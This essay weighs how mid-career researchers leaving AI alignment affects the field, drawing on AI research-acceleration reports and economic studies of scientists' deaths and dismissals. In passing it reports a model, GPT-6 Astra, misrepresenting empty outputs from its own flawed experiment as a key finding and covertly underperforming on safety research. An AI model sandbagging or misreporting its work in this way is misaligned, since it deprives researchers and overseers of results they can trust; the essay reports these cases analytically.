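Johannes Heidecke's career fits the compounding argument more closely. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, wrote that Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. If he had left the field in his second year, it would have lost someone about a year from running one of its largest teams, and hardly anyone would have noticed. He left OpenAI in July 2026 as an established lead, and Saachi Jain became interim head while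 the company looked for a permanent replacement. How much the field loses depends on what Heidecke does next.

All of these people's departures made the news. When a researcher in her third year leaves a nonprofit of eight people, usually nobody outside her circle knows which of the four outcomes followed.

### What a move can still cost

Even a researcher who stays in alignment is less useful for a while after she changes jobs. In the example above, 12 of the 20 people who left their jobs stayed in alignment research. If each of them lost four months of useful work while settling in, the field would lose four researcher-years, as much as it would lose from the four exits in their first full year. The field would keep losing that much to the exits every year afterwards, while the people who stayed in alignment would have recovered.

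A group that leaves together can do more damage to the old team, because the juniors lose both their supervisor and the colleague who might have replaced her. Resignations on principle also change the balance of opinion among those who stay. Mrinank Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026. His farewell letter listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that had gone into production, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*. Anthropic can keep using defences like these without him. But he also wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, and when people who object to such pressure leave, fewer remain on the team to resist it.

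A mentor who changes jobs can also become bound by a company's confidentiality rules. A researcher at a nonprofit may publish most of her results, including some failures, and discuss unfinished work with fellows and students from anywhere. If she joins an AI company and starts experimenting on unreleased models, she can still train her colleagues, but outsiders learn much less from her. She can also run experiments she couldn't run before. Retention figures count both jobs the same way, but whether the field gains overall from her move depends on how much her new work needs access to those models.

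Few former fellows seem to have moved to capabilities work. One of the 72 respondents in 2024 worked on capabilities, though MATS named two others who had replied too late to be counted. One of the 18 people in the extension group had joined a leading AI company in a technical role outside safety. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 people worked at such companies outside the safety teams. If he classed all 30 as having left AI safety, they made up nearly a quarter of the people who had left. Even a few such moves matter, because these people may use skills they learned in alignment to speed up development of the systems that alignment researchers are trying to make safe.

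A researcher can also drift into capabilities work without changing jobs. When Heidecke left, OpenAI's safety teams began reporting to a vice-president in charge of both research and safety. This arrangement may help by bringing safety researchers closer to the models while there is still time to change them. But a manager who oversees both kinds of work can also move people gradually from one to the other, and a count of departures would miss those moves.

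### Weighing one move: Geoffrey Irving

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He started there in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he announced that he was leaving for family reasons. He planned to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment research nonprofit.

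AISI loses a good deal. When Irving started, about 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 80% was on broader matters, divided among most of the institute's research teams. He also advised officials, and within days of arriving he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Few people can talk to both machine learning researchers and ministers' advisers. Irving is staying on as an adviser, which should reduce the loss. He used the announcement to invite experienced research directors to apply for his job, but if one comes from another alignment group, that group will have the vacancy instead.

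Alignment research probably gains from Irving's move. By the end of his previous job, alignment took up only about a fifth of his technical advising. Even if raising money and hiring staff take half his time at the nonprofit, he could give alignment more than twice as large a share as before. He plans to pursue several approaches at once because he thinks no single one is very likely to work. The nonprofit should also create new research jobs, though it will have to hire some experienced people away from other employers to supervise the beginners.

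When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside, because most of what he wanted to do seemed to need an AI company's models and computing power. He now calls that "a bad take". He thinks safety teams at AI companies pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organisations can try others. He was explaining his own career choice, so he may be biased, but he has worked in both settings and his argument is plausible.

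He was moving for his family, so AISI may not have been able to keep him in the same role. The realistic alternative was another job in the Bay Area, quite possibly at an AI company. Compared with that, a new nonprofit looks good for the field, if it can raise money and find staff.

He had this option because he was an established lead whom funders and researchers knew. A third-year researcher who had to move for the same reason would need an alignment employer in her new city or one that allowed remote work. If she found neither, she would probably take a job outside the field.

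## How short timelines and AI research tools change the argument

The pipeline model, in which recruits take five years to become leads and then train recruits of their own, assumes that the field will need human leads for decades. AI progress has made that doubtful. Some think a pipeline of five years or more no longer matters, because AI will be doing most alignment research before anyone who starts now becomes a lead. Others think good judgement becomes scarcer as experiments get easier to run. If one researcher with AI agents can run as many experiments in a week as a whole team once did, somebody still has to choose the experiments and decide which results to believe.

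### What a short horizon takes away

Suppose that after some number of years an extra human lead makes no difference, because AI directs research better or because the important decisions have already been made. The table uses the pipeline model's illustrative values to show how many years of leadership the field loses before that point if a researcher one year from becoming a lead leaves now. The last column gives the same count for a new recruit, including anyone the recruit later trains.

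| Years until extra leads stop mattering | Her own years as a lead | Years from leads she trains, and leads they train | A new recruit, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

She has a 36% chance of becoming a lead a year from now. With a three-year limit, she could then lead for at most two years, or 1.9 on average after allowing for a 10% chance that she leaves between those two years. Her expected time as a lead is therefore 36% of 1.9 years, or about 0.7 years.

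Losses that pass down through trainees take at least one training generation to appear, so there are none over three years. They make up about a quarter of total losses over ten years and almost two-thirds over 20.

If timelines are short, losing a mid-career researcher is still a direct loss, and it is harder to repair. Over 20 years, keeping her adds as much leadership as finding two or three new recruits. The equivalent is three recruits over ten years and about six over six years. Over three years, no number of recruits would be enough. Someone with short timelines should care less about compounding but still prefer keeping her to running another course for beginners.

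That preference applies to fewer people than it may seem to. With a three-year limit, a researcher with only two years in the field cannot lead in time either, so on this measure keeping her is worth no more than recruiting a beginner. The table also leaves out the work people do before they lead. An experienced entrant from machine learning might also replace the departing researcher sooner than a graduate could.

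Most people are unsure how long the horizon is. If a funder gives equal odds to three years and 20, the expected loss from the researcher's exit is 4.8 years of leadership. The people she would have trained account for 60% of that, because the 20-year case adds much more to the average. Even if a year of leadership is worth ten times as much when only three remain, their share is still just over a third, which is too much to ignore.

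### How fast AI research is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that the horizon may be short. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment, using staffing data, employee surveys, about 15 interviews and performance data that covered unreleased models. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the faster improvement. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

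The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It dropped to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion partly on trust. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the qualifier "well-defined tasks". The omission matters here because much of alignment research is not well defined.

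Some readers extrapolated from the report to very short timelines. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. If Todd is right, a researcher who becomes a lead next winter will have almost no time to lead, so special efforts to retain people are worthwhile only for existing leads. Extrapolation is a weak way to forecast, but recent cautious forecasts have done badly too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

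Measurements of individual researchers also show large gains. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but under standard economic assumptions Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

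### Research with a score and research without one

AI systems already do better at one kind of alignment research than experienced people who have a day to try it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a failure to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy. Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, scored it on public benchmarks and tried again.

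Across ten failures, the best methods greatly reduced the problem while largely preserving the model's other abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the system had not optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced researchers to devise methods for the same benchmarks in up to eight hours, and the automated methods performed better. Giving the system a human's idea as its starting point did not help, and of these findings, this one counts most against the view that the field will miss its departing researchers' judgement.

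The study covers a favourable case, though. Eight hours is not long to develop a training method, and the researchers might have done much better in a month. Each of the ten failures also came with benchmarks, so somebody had already decided what counts as deception and how to score it. Chen and colleagues chose these failures for this reason, and contrast them with problems where people cannot easily tell whether a solution works. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which presents the work, says that measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to its common failures, is "enormously challenging".

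Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, though it looks like experimental work. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no reliable signal of progress. If automated experiments become plentiful first, people who can specify what to measure become more valuable. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, similarly expects AI to take over tasks with a checkable score while people decide which scores are worth raising and why. Both papers argue for a boundary between what AI will automate and what people will do, but neither measures where it lies.

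Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models in October met 65% of the standards that apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the empty answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

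Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the best score had risen to 82% by mid-November, from Claude Fable 5.2, but that none of the six models met the full standard on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. In a separate test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved at most 15% of the improvement that the paper's technique gave.

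These results suggest that experienced people still judge research better than models do. But Epoch's work is not alignment research, and Owen and Bye used only one technique for comparison. A gain of 17 points in a few weeks is also very fast, and Epoch has already handed part of one task, making basic charts, to AI. If a researcher is two years from leading today, models could catch up with her by the time she gets there.

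### Judgement when experiments are cheap

Suppose a study takes 100 hours, with 80 spent running experiments and 20 spent on judgement, meaning choosing the experiments and checking the results. If AI makes running the experiments ten times faster, the study takes 28 hours, 20 of which are still judgement. A team of five that used to need one person's time for judgement would now need between three and four people's. If only one person on the team can still do that work, she becomes the bottleneck, and her departure stops much more work than it used to. If AI also halves the time that judgement takes, the team still needs nearly three people for it.

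Employers who spoke to MATS in late 2025 had noticed a similar pattern among engineers. Some teams at the leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build entire features by themselves. Senior engineers got far more out of these tools than juniors. They could spot bad designs and tell the agent what to change, while juniors often accepted the code as it was and produced tangled programs that somebody later had to rewrite. MATS concluded that automation may raise the standard human contributors have to meet.

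The interviewees are mostly senior, the finding concerns engineering more than research, and agents have improved a lot in the year since. Still, the mistake the interviewees describe in juniors resembles the one GPT-6 Astra made with its own experiment. If neither a model nor its user can distinguish a faulty result from a valid one, working faster produces more false results.

Whether AI helps junior or senior researchers more may depend on how independently it works. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, draws on earlier work with Eduard Talamàs, in which AI that only assists people mostly helps those who know least, while AI that works by itself mostly helps those who know most. A chatbot that answers questions lets a beginner do things she could not do before, while agents that run experiments overnight are most useful to someone who can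 tell which results are worth reading. Alignment teams are moving from chatbots to agents, so the advantage should be shifting towards experienced researchers. Their outside offers will probably rise for the same reason, which makes them harder to keep.

### Who pays to train a junior

Many professions train juniors by giving them the dull work. Luis Garicano points out in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm can bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts. The firm relies on that income because, as the economist Gary Becker identified, a firm that pays to teach somebody a general skill may then lose her to a rival. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has less reason to hire first-year associates.

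In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) worked out when such apprenticeships survive. In the underlying model, which Kellogg Insight (2026) explains in plain terms, the apprentice cannot afford to pay for training and cannot simply promise to pay later. The apprentice works for the master instead, which gives the master a reason to prolong the training. AI makes a novice's work less valuable but may make a trained expert's work more valuable, which Rayo describes as "a race between the two".

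*Training in the Age of AI* finds that training is guaranteed to stay at least as profitable as before if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make it collapse.

A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces one unit a year, both sides discount the future at a yearly rate *r*, and training lasts *T* years without pay. The apprentice can leave at any time and earn whatever she can already produce. To keep her until the end, the master must hold back enough knowledge that finishing is worth more to her than leaving, so after *t* years she can produce at most e^(−r(T − t)). The discounted value of all her work to the master is then T · e^(−rT), which is highest when T = 1/r. At that length,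 she starts at 1/e of full productivity, or about 37%.

If *r* is 20%, training lasts five years. AI that is a quarter as productive as a graduate changes nothing, because the apprentice starts above that level anyway. If AI is half as productive as a graduate, the apprentice has to start at that level, training shrinks to three and a half years, and the master's income from it falls by 6%. If AI is 80% as productive, training lasts just over a year and the master's income from it falls by half. Any fixed cost of taking on an apprentice could then be enough to stop the master from offering training.

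In Ide's model, novices compete to work with the best experts and pick up their tacit knowledge. Automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately but gives novices fewer chances to learn, so each generation may know less than it otherwise would, and long-run growth can suffer.

There are signs of this in ordinary hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic and the higher interest rates that followed could also have contributed to the decline, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for shocks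 to each firm. Payroll records cannot show whether the missing beginners would have become experts.

The alignment organisations that spoke to MATS expected a similar pattern, with demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical work falling within two to five years. However, nobody has published payroll data for the field, and its training programmes are still expanding. The lack of supervisors would keep juniors out even if AI did none of their work.

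Donors also pay the stipends of many alignment fellows, so a fellow's work does not have to cover the expense of training her. A donor who cares about the whole field loses nothing when a nonprofit trains her and another alignment group hires her. But mentors give up time, and part of what they get in return is the experiments that fellows run. If an AI agent can run those experiments overnight, mentors have to take on fellows mainly for the sake of the field. Some will, but others may not take fellows in busy years. Donors could pay mentors for their time, but that would not give mentors more hours.

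### Whether AI can do the mentoring

A lead can give each junior a few hours a week, while a model can give her as many as she wants and read all her code and every transcript before commenting. She could ask it to find flaws in her plan, or to list other explanations for a result, before she takes up anyone's time. If models become good enough at this, the number of leads will no longer limit how many juniors the field can train, and the compounding argument will lose its central premise.

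AI could also speed up the slowest part of the training, which is learning to choose projects. If agents cut a six-month project to two months, a junior researcher could finish 12 projects in two years instead of four projects. If the newest automated researchers do no better with an expert's ideas than without them, she may also not need to learn as much research taste from senior researchers as her predecessors did.

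Teams could also keep more of their know-how when people leave. Unlike the laser builders of the 1970s, an AI agent leaves a record of every command, including those from failed runs. A newcomer could use a model to search these records and learn that the team tried her idea in March, but a fault in the scoring script spoiled the result. She could find this out without knowing which colleague to ask, even if that colleague had left.

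The part about records is the most convincing. Much of what experimental alignment researchers do happens on a computer, so teams can record far more of their work than a laser laboratory could. The records still omit any reasoning that researchers kept to themselves. If a researcher distrusted a graph and dropped the project without saying why, a model could not tell from the logs why the project stopped.

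The evidence on feedback is less encouraging. A junior who asked GPT-6 Astra to review its own experiment might well have received a review that called the empty answers an important discovery. Juniors most need a mentor to catch mistakes like that. A model that rates its own output above better human work could also teach a junior to favor AI output. Employers told MATS about juniors who already accepted AI output too readily. Ide also considers AI assistants that give novices expertise that used to take years of work to gain. These assistants can partly make up for lost training posts, but they can also weaken novices' incentive to learn by doing the work themselves.

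AI mentors pose a further problem in alignment that they would not pose in a law firm, because they might covertly underperform on safety research. frmsaul points to OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra had done so. An experienced researcher who expected more from the model might notice, but a beginner could hardly tell whether an AI mentor was holding back or had nothing to add.

When AI agents have done most of a project, it is also harder to judge from the finished paper whether the candidate can work independently. A supervisor who watched her question the agents' results can still offer useful evidence of this, so human mentors may matter more for hiring even though AI reduces the need for them to teach technique.

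Nobody seems to have compared juniors who learned mainly from AI with juniors who learned from a lead. METR's pilot suggests a way to do it. Programmes could randomly assign fellows to one kind of mentoring or the other and, after six months, have them all review the same results without AI. Some of the results would contain faults like the one in Astra's experiment, and the programmes would count how many each fellow caught.

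## What studies of departures in other fields found

Nobody has measured how an experienced researcher's departure affects an alignment team or its junior members. Comparing the team's work before and after the departure would not isolate the effect, because people often leave when a project is failing or a manager is bad, and the team might have done worse anyway. A fair test needs departures unrelated to how the work was going.

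Economists have studied such departures using the early deaths of scientists and inventors, and the Nazi government's dismissal of professors in 1933 for their ancestry or politics. In each case, they can compare the colleagues left behind with similar people who lost no colleagues. If both groups were following the same trend before the loss and diverge afterwards, the loss probably caused the difference.

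### Coauthors of star scientists

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang started with more than 10,000 elite American life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 248 had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. The economists excluded 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. The remaining 112 had an average of 47 coauthors each on the faculties of American medical schools.

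The economists matched 96% of these coauthors with coauthors of stars who had not died, pairing people with similar career lengths, publication records and histories of working with their star. After the death, the bereaved coauthors' yearly output fell by about 8%, counting papers in highly cited journals for more. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%. The gap took three or four years to become clear, and it never closed. The economists suggest that the bereaved coauthors kept using the star's last ideas for a while, and that many did not feel the absence until they next applied for a grant.

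The study could not detect a larger loss among the star's closest collaborators. The average pair had not published together for nine years. Overlap in subject mattered much more, as the estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics were nearest to the star's, and between 6% and 7% for everyone else. Coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more than those far away. Coauthors therefore seem to have suffered mainly from losing the star's ideas, and much less from losing practical help.

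The result depends on how eminent the dead scientist was. Coauthors of the most cited stars lost about 11%, while coauthors of the other stars lost about 3%, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups is only marginally significant. Even so, Azoulay and colleagues expected the deaths of "humdrum" scientists to have smaller effects, and most mid-career researchers are more like them than like stars.

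The study also offers little evidence about training, because the coauthors were faculty members, many of whom ran their own laboratories. About 8% had once trained under the star and lost no more than the rest, but by then they had posts of their own. The one hint that juniors are more exposed is that the loss was largest for the youngest coauthors and shrank steadily with age, until it disappeared among those more than 25 years past their last degree.

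### Co-inventors of ordinary inventors

Studies of less famous people are more useful here, and the best is *Team-specific capital and innovation* (2018), by Jaravel, Petkova and Bell. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. On average, these inventors had applied for only two or three patents. They matched each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors of the inventors who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of their matches.

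The records do not give causes of death, so some co-inventors may have expected the death. But the results held when the economists left out anyone who had ever claimed a tax deduction for high medical costs. The two groups of co-inventors also had similar trends in earnings and patents until the year of the death.

Eight years after an inventor died, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was down 15%, and the average fall over the whole period after the death was about 9%. Most of that fall was in work the pair would have done together, since patents that survivors filed without the dead partner fell by only about 3%.

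After an inventor died, colleagues at the same firm who had never patented with them became slightly more likely to be employed and filed slightly more patents, perhaps because the death freed up a promotion or part of a budget. The co-inventors' other co-inventors showed no effect. In this setting, a death damaged a few partnerships but left the rest of the organisation more or less intact.

Losses were larger when the partner who died had been the higher earner. They were also substantial when the two had earned similar amounts, but the death of a lower-earning partner had no detectable effect. These estimates are rough because each uses only part of the sample. If alignment teams are similar, a research lead might manage fairly well after losing a third-year researcher, while the researcher's peers and the juniors she had helped would be affected more. An employer who asked only the lead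 about the departure would then underestimate the harm.

### Shared experience and headcount

Jaravel and colleagues tested whether hiring a replacement is enough when a team loses a member. They looked at survivors who had many inventors with the same specialism at their employer and in their area. These survivors found new partners sooner than others did, but their earnings and patents fell just as much.

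The length of the partnership predicted the loss much better. The survivor lost about twice as much when the pair's first joint patent came four years earlier than average. Jaravel and his co-authors conclude that inventors learn to work with a particular partner over years and have to start again with a new one. They do not present this as proof that longer partnerships caused the larger losses, since pairs who got on well from the start may also have met earlier in life. To reduce this problem, they counted the years since the first joint patent whether or not the pair had kept working together, and adjusted for the survivor's age.

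*Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* found a similar pattern in hospitals. It used claims from Medicare, the American public health insurance program mainly for older people, to study patients who had one of two heart procedures. One doctor performs the procedure and others look after the patient during the hospital stay. The more these doctors had worked together before, the fewer patients died. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely cases differ) in shared experience cut deaths within 30 days by 10–14%. On this evidence, a hospital that replaced one of the doctors with an equally qualified one who hadn't worked with the others would get somewhat worse results, even with the same headcount.

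That study is about who works with whom, whether or not anyone leaves. The closest evidence on departures of living people comes from *Teams and Bankruptcy*, in which Baghai, Silva and Ye followed American inventors after their employers went bankrupt. Inventors who had depended on a team later produced fewer and less influential patents. But past collaborators often moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive.

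Bankruptcy disrupts much more than teams, so it isolates the effect of disrupting a team less well than a sudden death does. But it resembles what happens when an alignment organisation loses its funder. Three former teammates would probably be more productive if one new employer hired them together than if three employers hired them separately. The same reasoning applies to a group that resigns together to found a new organisation.

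### Students of dismissed professors

None of this evidence shows whether losing senior people leads to fewer senior people later, the central claim of the compounding argument. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) comes closest. It studies German mathematics after April 1933, when a new law expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, including the universities. By the end of 1934, 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors had gone.

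"Professor" here means anyone with the right to teach at a university, down to the most junior rank. Only 18 of the 41 held a chair. The 41 had an average age of 43, against 50 for those who stayed. They made up 18% of the profession but had produced 47% of its recent output, weighted by citations.

The losses were very uneven. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians, and David Hilbert told the Nazi education minister that there was really no mathematics there any more. Berlin lost five of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

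These dismissals are useful to study because the government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, not by how their students were doing. The affected departments had already been better than average, so Waldinger compared each one with its own past and checked that affected and unaffected departments had been on similar trends. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once and could hardly keep supervising their students. Their posts often stayed empty for years, partly because the German states did not want to pay a pension and a salary for the same chair.

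Waldinger then traced the careers of all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He rated each department by the citations to its professors' work, and used the dismissals to work out how much that rating affected students. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in a department's rating, and a fall of the same size would have the opposite effect.

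| Outcome for a doctoral student | Average | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Received any citations in a lifetime | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are very large, since a student's chance of becoming a full professor changed by about half its average value. The estimates control for the number of students per professor, so they measure the effect of having weaker teachers separately from that of having fewer. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), careers suffered most among students whose supervisors had been highly cited.

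The pipeline model left this out because it assumed that a constant 40% of remaining recruits become leads. If weaker supervision halved that share across the field, the number of leads would grow by about 1.2% a year instead of 6.9%. Ordinary turnover is very unlikely to cause a drop that large. But even if the share fell only from 40% to 36%, growth would drop to 5.9%, the same as if annual retention had fallen from 90% to about 88%. Departures may therefore reduce the supply of leads both by removing candidates and by making the remaining candidates less likely to succeed.

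Most of the dismissed professors stayed in mathematics, many of them in the United States, but their students in Germany still lost them. Juniors in alignment can also lose a supervisor who moves to another group. Waldinger's study does not show whether students at the professors' new universities gained as much as the German students lost.

### Colleagues of dismissed professors

The professors who stayed were apparently unharmed. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) looked at physicists, chemists and mathematicians in all the German universities and found that losing colleagues from their own department made no difference to their output, even when the colleagues had been outstanding.

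An earlier version of the paper, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009), gives more detail. Waldinger also defined colleagues more narrowly, so that a theoretical physicist's peers were only the other theoretical physicists in the department, and still found no effect. He then considered whether a real loss might have been hidden because the professors who stayed worked harder when more chairs were vacant, received extra money, or took over the laboratories of those who had gone. He found no sign that promotions or grants had shifted in their favour, and the results were much the same in mathematics and theoretical physics, where laboratories hardly matter.

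By contrast, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by 16.5%. (Mathematicians published together too rarely to study.) The loss affected only recent collaborators. Scientists who had not published with the dismissed person in the previous four years saw no drop in output. Many of these coauthors worked at other universities, so working on the same project mattered more than being in the same building.

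In one version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger's explanation is that students depend on their local department because they do not yet know many people outside it, while established professors have collaborators elsewhere and can do without a colleague in their own department.

By contrast, Bosquet and his co-authors found that colleagues did affect one another's research, even if they never wrote together. They used a French national contest that determines where academics work, and the effects appeared when they looked at narrow groups with the same specialism, gender and age range. Their finding and Waldinger's could both be right, because German scientists in the 1930s and French academics may have relied on their departments to different degrees. Waldinger's result is best read as evidence that the effect on established colleagues is small compared with the effect on students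 and coauthors.

An alignment team of five is more like a set of coauthors than a university department, since most of its members work on the same few projects. The other safety teams in the same company correspond to the department. If the German pattern holds, a departure would hardly affect those teams, but it would affect the departing researcher's collaborators and any juniors who had no other source of advice.

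### Newcomers who arrive after a star dies

A departure can also make room for other researchers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how a scientist's death affects their research subject as well as the people close to them.

The economists studied 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active. About half had been ill for a long time, and 41% died suddenly. To define subfields without relying on who knew whom, the economists took each paper that a scientist had led in the last five years of life and used a search tool to find articles with similar content. Each resulting set of articles counted as a subfield. For one paper on yeast by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, the tool found 72 related articles. The economists compared the 452 scientists' 3,076 subfields with more than 31,000 subfields of similar eminent scientists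 who were still alive.

As in the earlier study, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield after the death, but people who had never worked with the star published markedly more, enough that the subfield as a whole grew relative to the others. Most of the extra work came from scientists in other fields, and hardly any came from the star's rivals. The extra work drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of it became highly cited.

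The economists found little evidence that stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. They think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own subfield. Most newcomers entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Fewer entered where the star's close collaborators could still influence funding or publication. In an earlier version of the work, Azoulay and Graff Zivin also concluded that outsiders entered only where existing researchers were reasonably open to outside ideas.

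A subfield's total output can rise even when collaborators publish less in it, because collaborators accounted for only about 11% of a subfield's papers before the death. Suppose a subfield produces 100 papers a year, 11 of them from collaborators. If the collaborators' output there falls by a fifth and everyone else's rises by 5% (both percentages are invented for this example), the subfield loses about two papers and gains between four and five, for a net gain of about two.

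The gain may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The economists left out the star's own papers, so they did not subtract the papers the star would have written. Newcomers to the subfield may also have written less in other subfields. The study shows that the subfield renewed itself, but not that science as a whole gained from the death.

In alignment, the finding applies to a few established leads at most, because people don't avoid interpretability for fear of contradicting a third-year researcher. If a famous lead dominates an agenda, others may hesitate to try a rival approach, and the lead's departure could bring in new ideas. Kidd wanted the field to pursue more agendas in parallel for a related reason. The field would gain most from such a departure if the newcomers who followed it came from outside alignment.

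The study is also evidence against an assumption often made in the compounding argument, that every lead's departure is a loss in proportion to the lead's reputation. A lead who has trained several capable people and then steps aside may do the field more good than one who keeps directing them for another ten years. The surge of outsiders is much weaker evidence about training, because the newcomers were already qualified scientists. Biomedical research had many such people in neighbouring subjects, and alignment has fewer.

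### How much carries over to alignment

| Finding | What it bears on | Relevance to a mid-career departure in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Coauthors of dead stars published less | Current output | Low, since few people at that stage are stars |
| Co-inventors of ordinary inventors patented less | Current output | Fairly high, but the loss is probably smaller |
| Doctors who had worked together lost fewer patients | Current output | Moderate, for close teams |
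| Students of dismissed professors had worse careers | Training of future leads | High for supervisors, lower for those who only help |
| Departmental colleagues were unaffected | Current output | Moderate, for other teams at the same employer |
| Outsiders entered a dead star's subfield | Direction of research | Low, except for dominant leads |

Only one of these findings directly concerns how people become senior. The rest measure the work of people who already know their trade, using papers, patents or patients' survival. They can show that a departure causes a large loss, but not that the loss compounds.

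The studies of current output allow a rough estimate of how much output collaborators lose when a colleague leaves. The average star had 47 coauthors, and an 8% loss for each adds up to the work of nearly four of them. The average inventor who died had three surviving co-inventors, and a 15% loss for each adds up to a little less than half of one person's work. A third-year alignment researcher with three regular collaborators is much more like the inventor. If she left and each collaborator lost between 3% (the fall in inventors' independent patents) and 15%, the total would be between about a tenth and a half of one researcher's output. Her own missing work would probably be the larger loss until somebody replaced her.

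That range may still be too high, because a researcher who changes jobs can still help her former colleagues. She can give notice, finish a draft, explain to her successor how the scoring script works and answer a question six months later. Collins's laser builders got much of what they needed from visits and telephone calls. The inventors who died could not help in these ways, and the dismissed German professors could write letters but were mostly abroad and starting again. The evidence from bankruptcies suggests that some of the loss remains even when everybody is alive and free to talk. How much remains will depend partly on whether the researcher's new employer lets her discuss her work.

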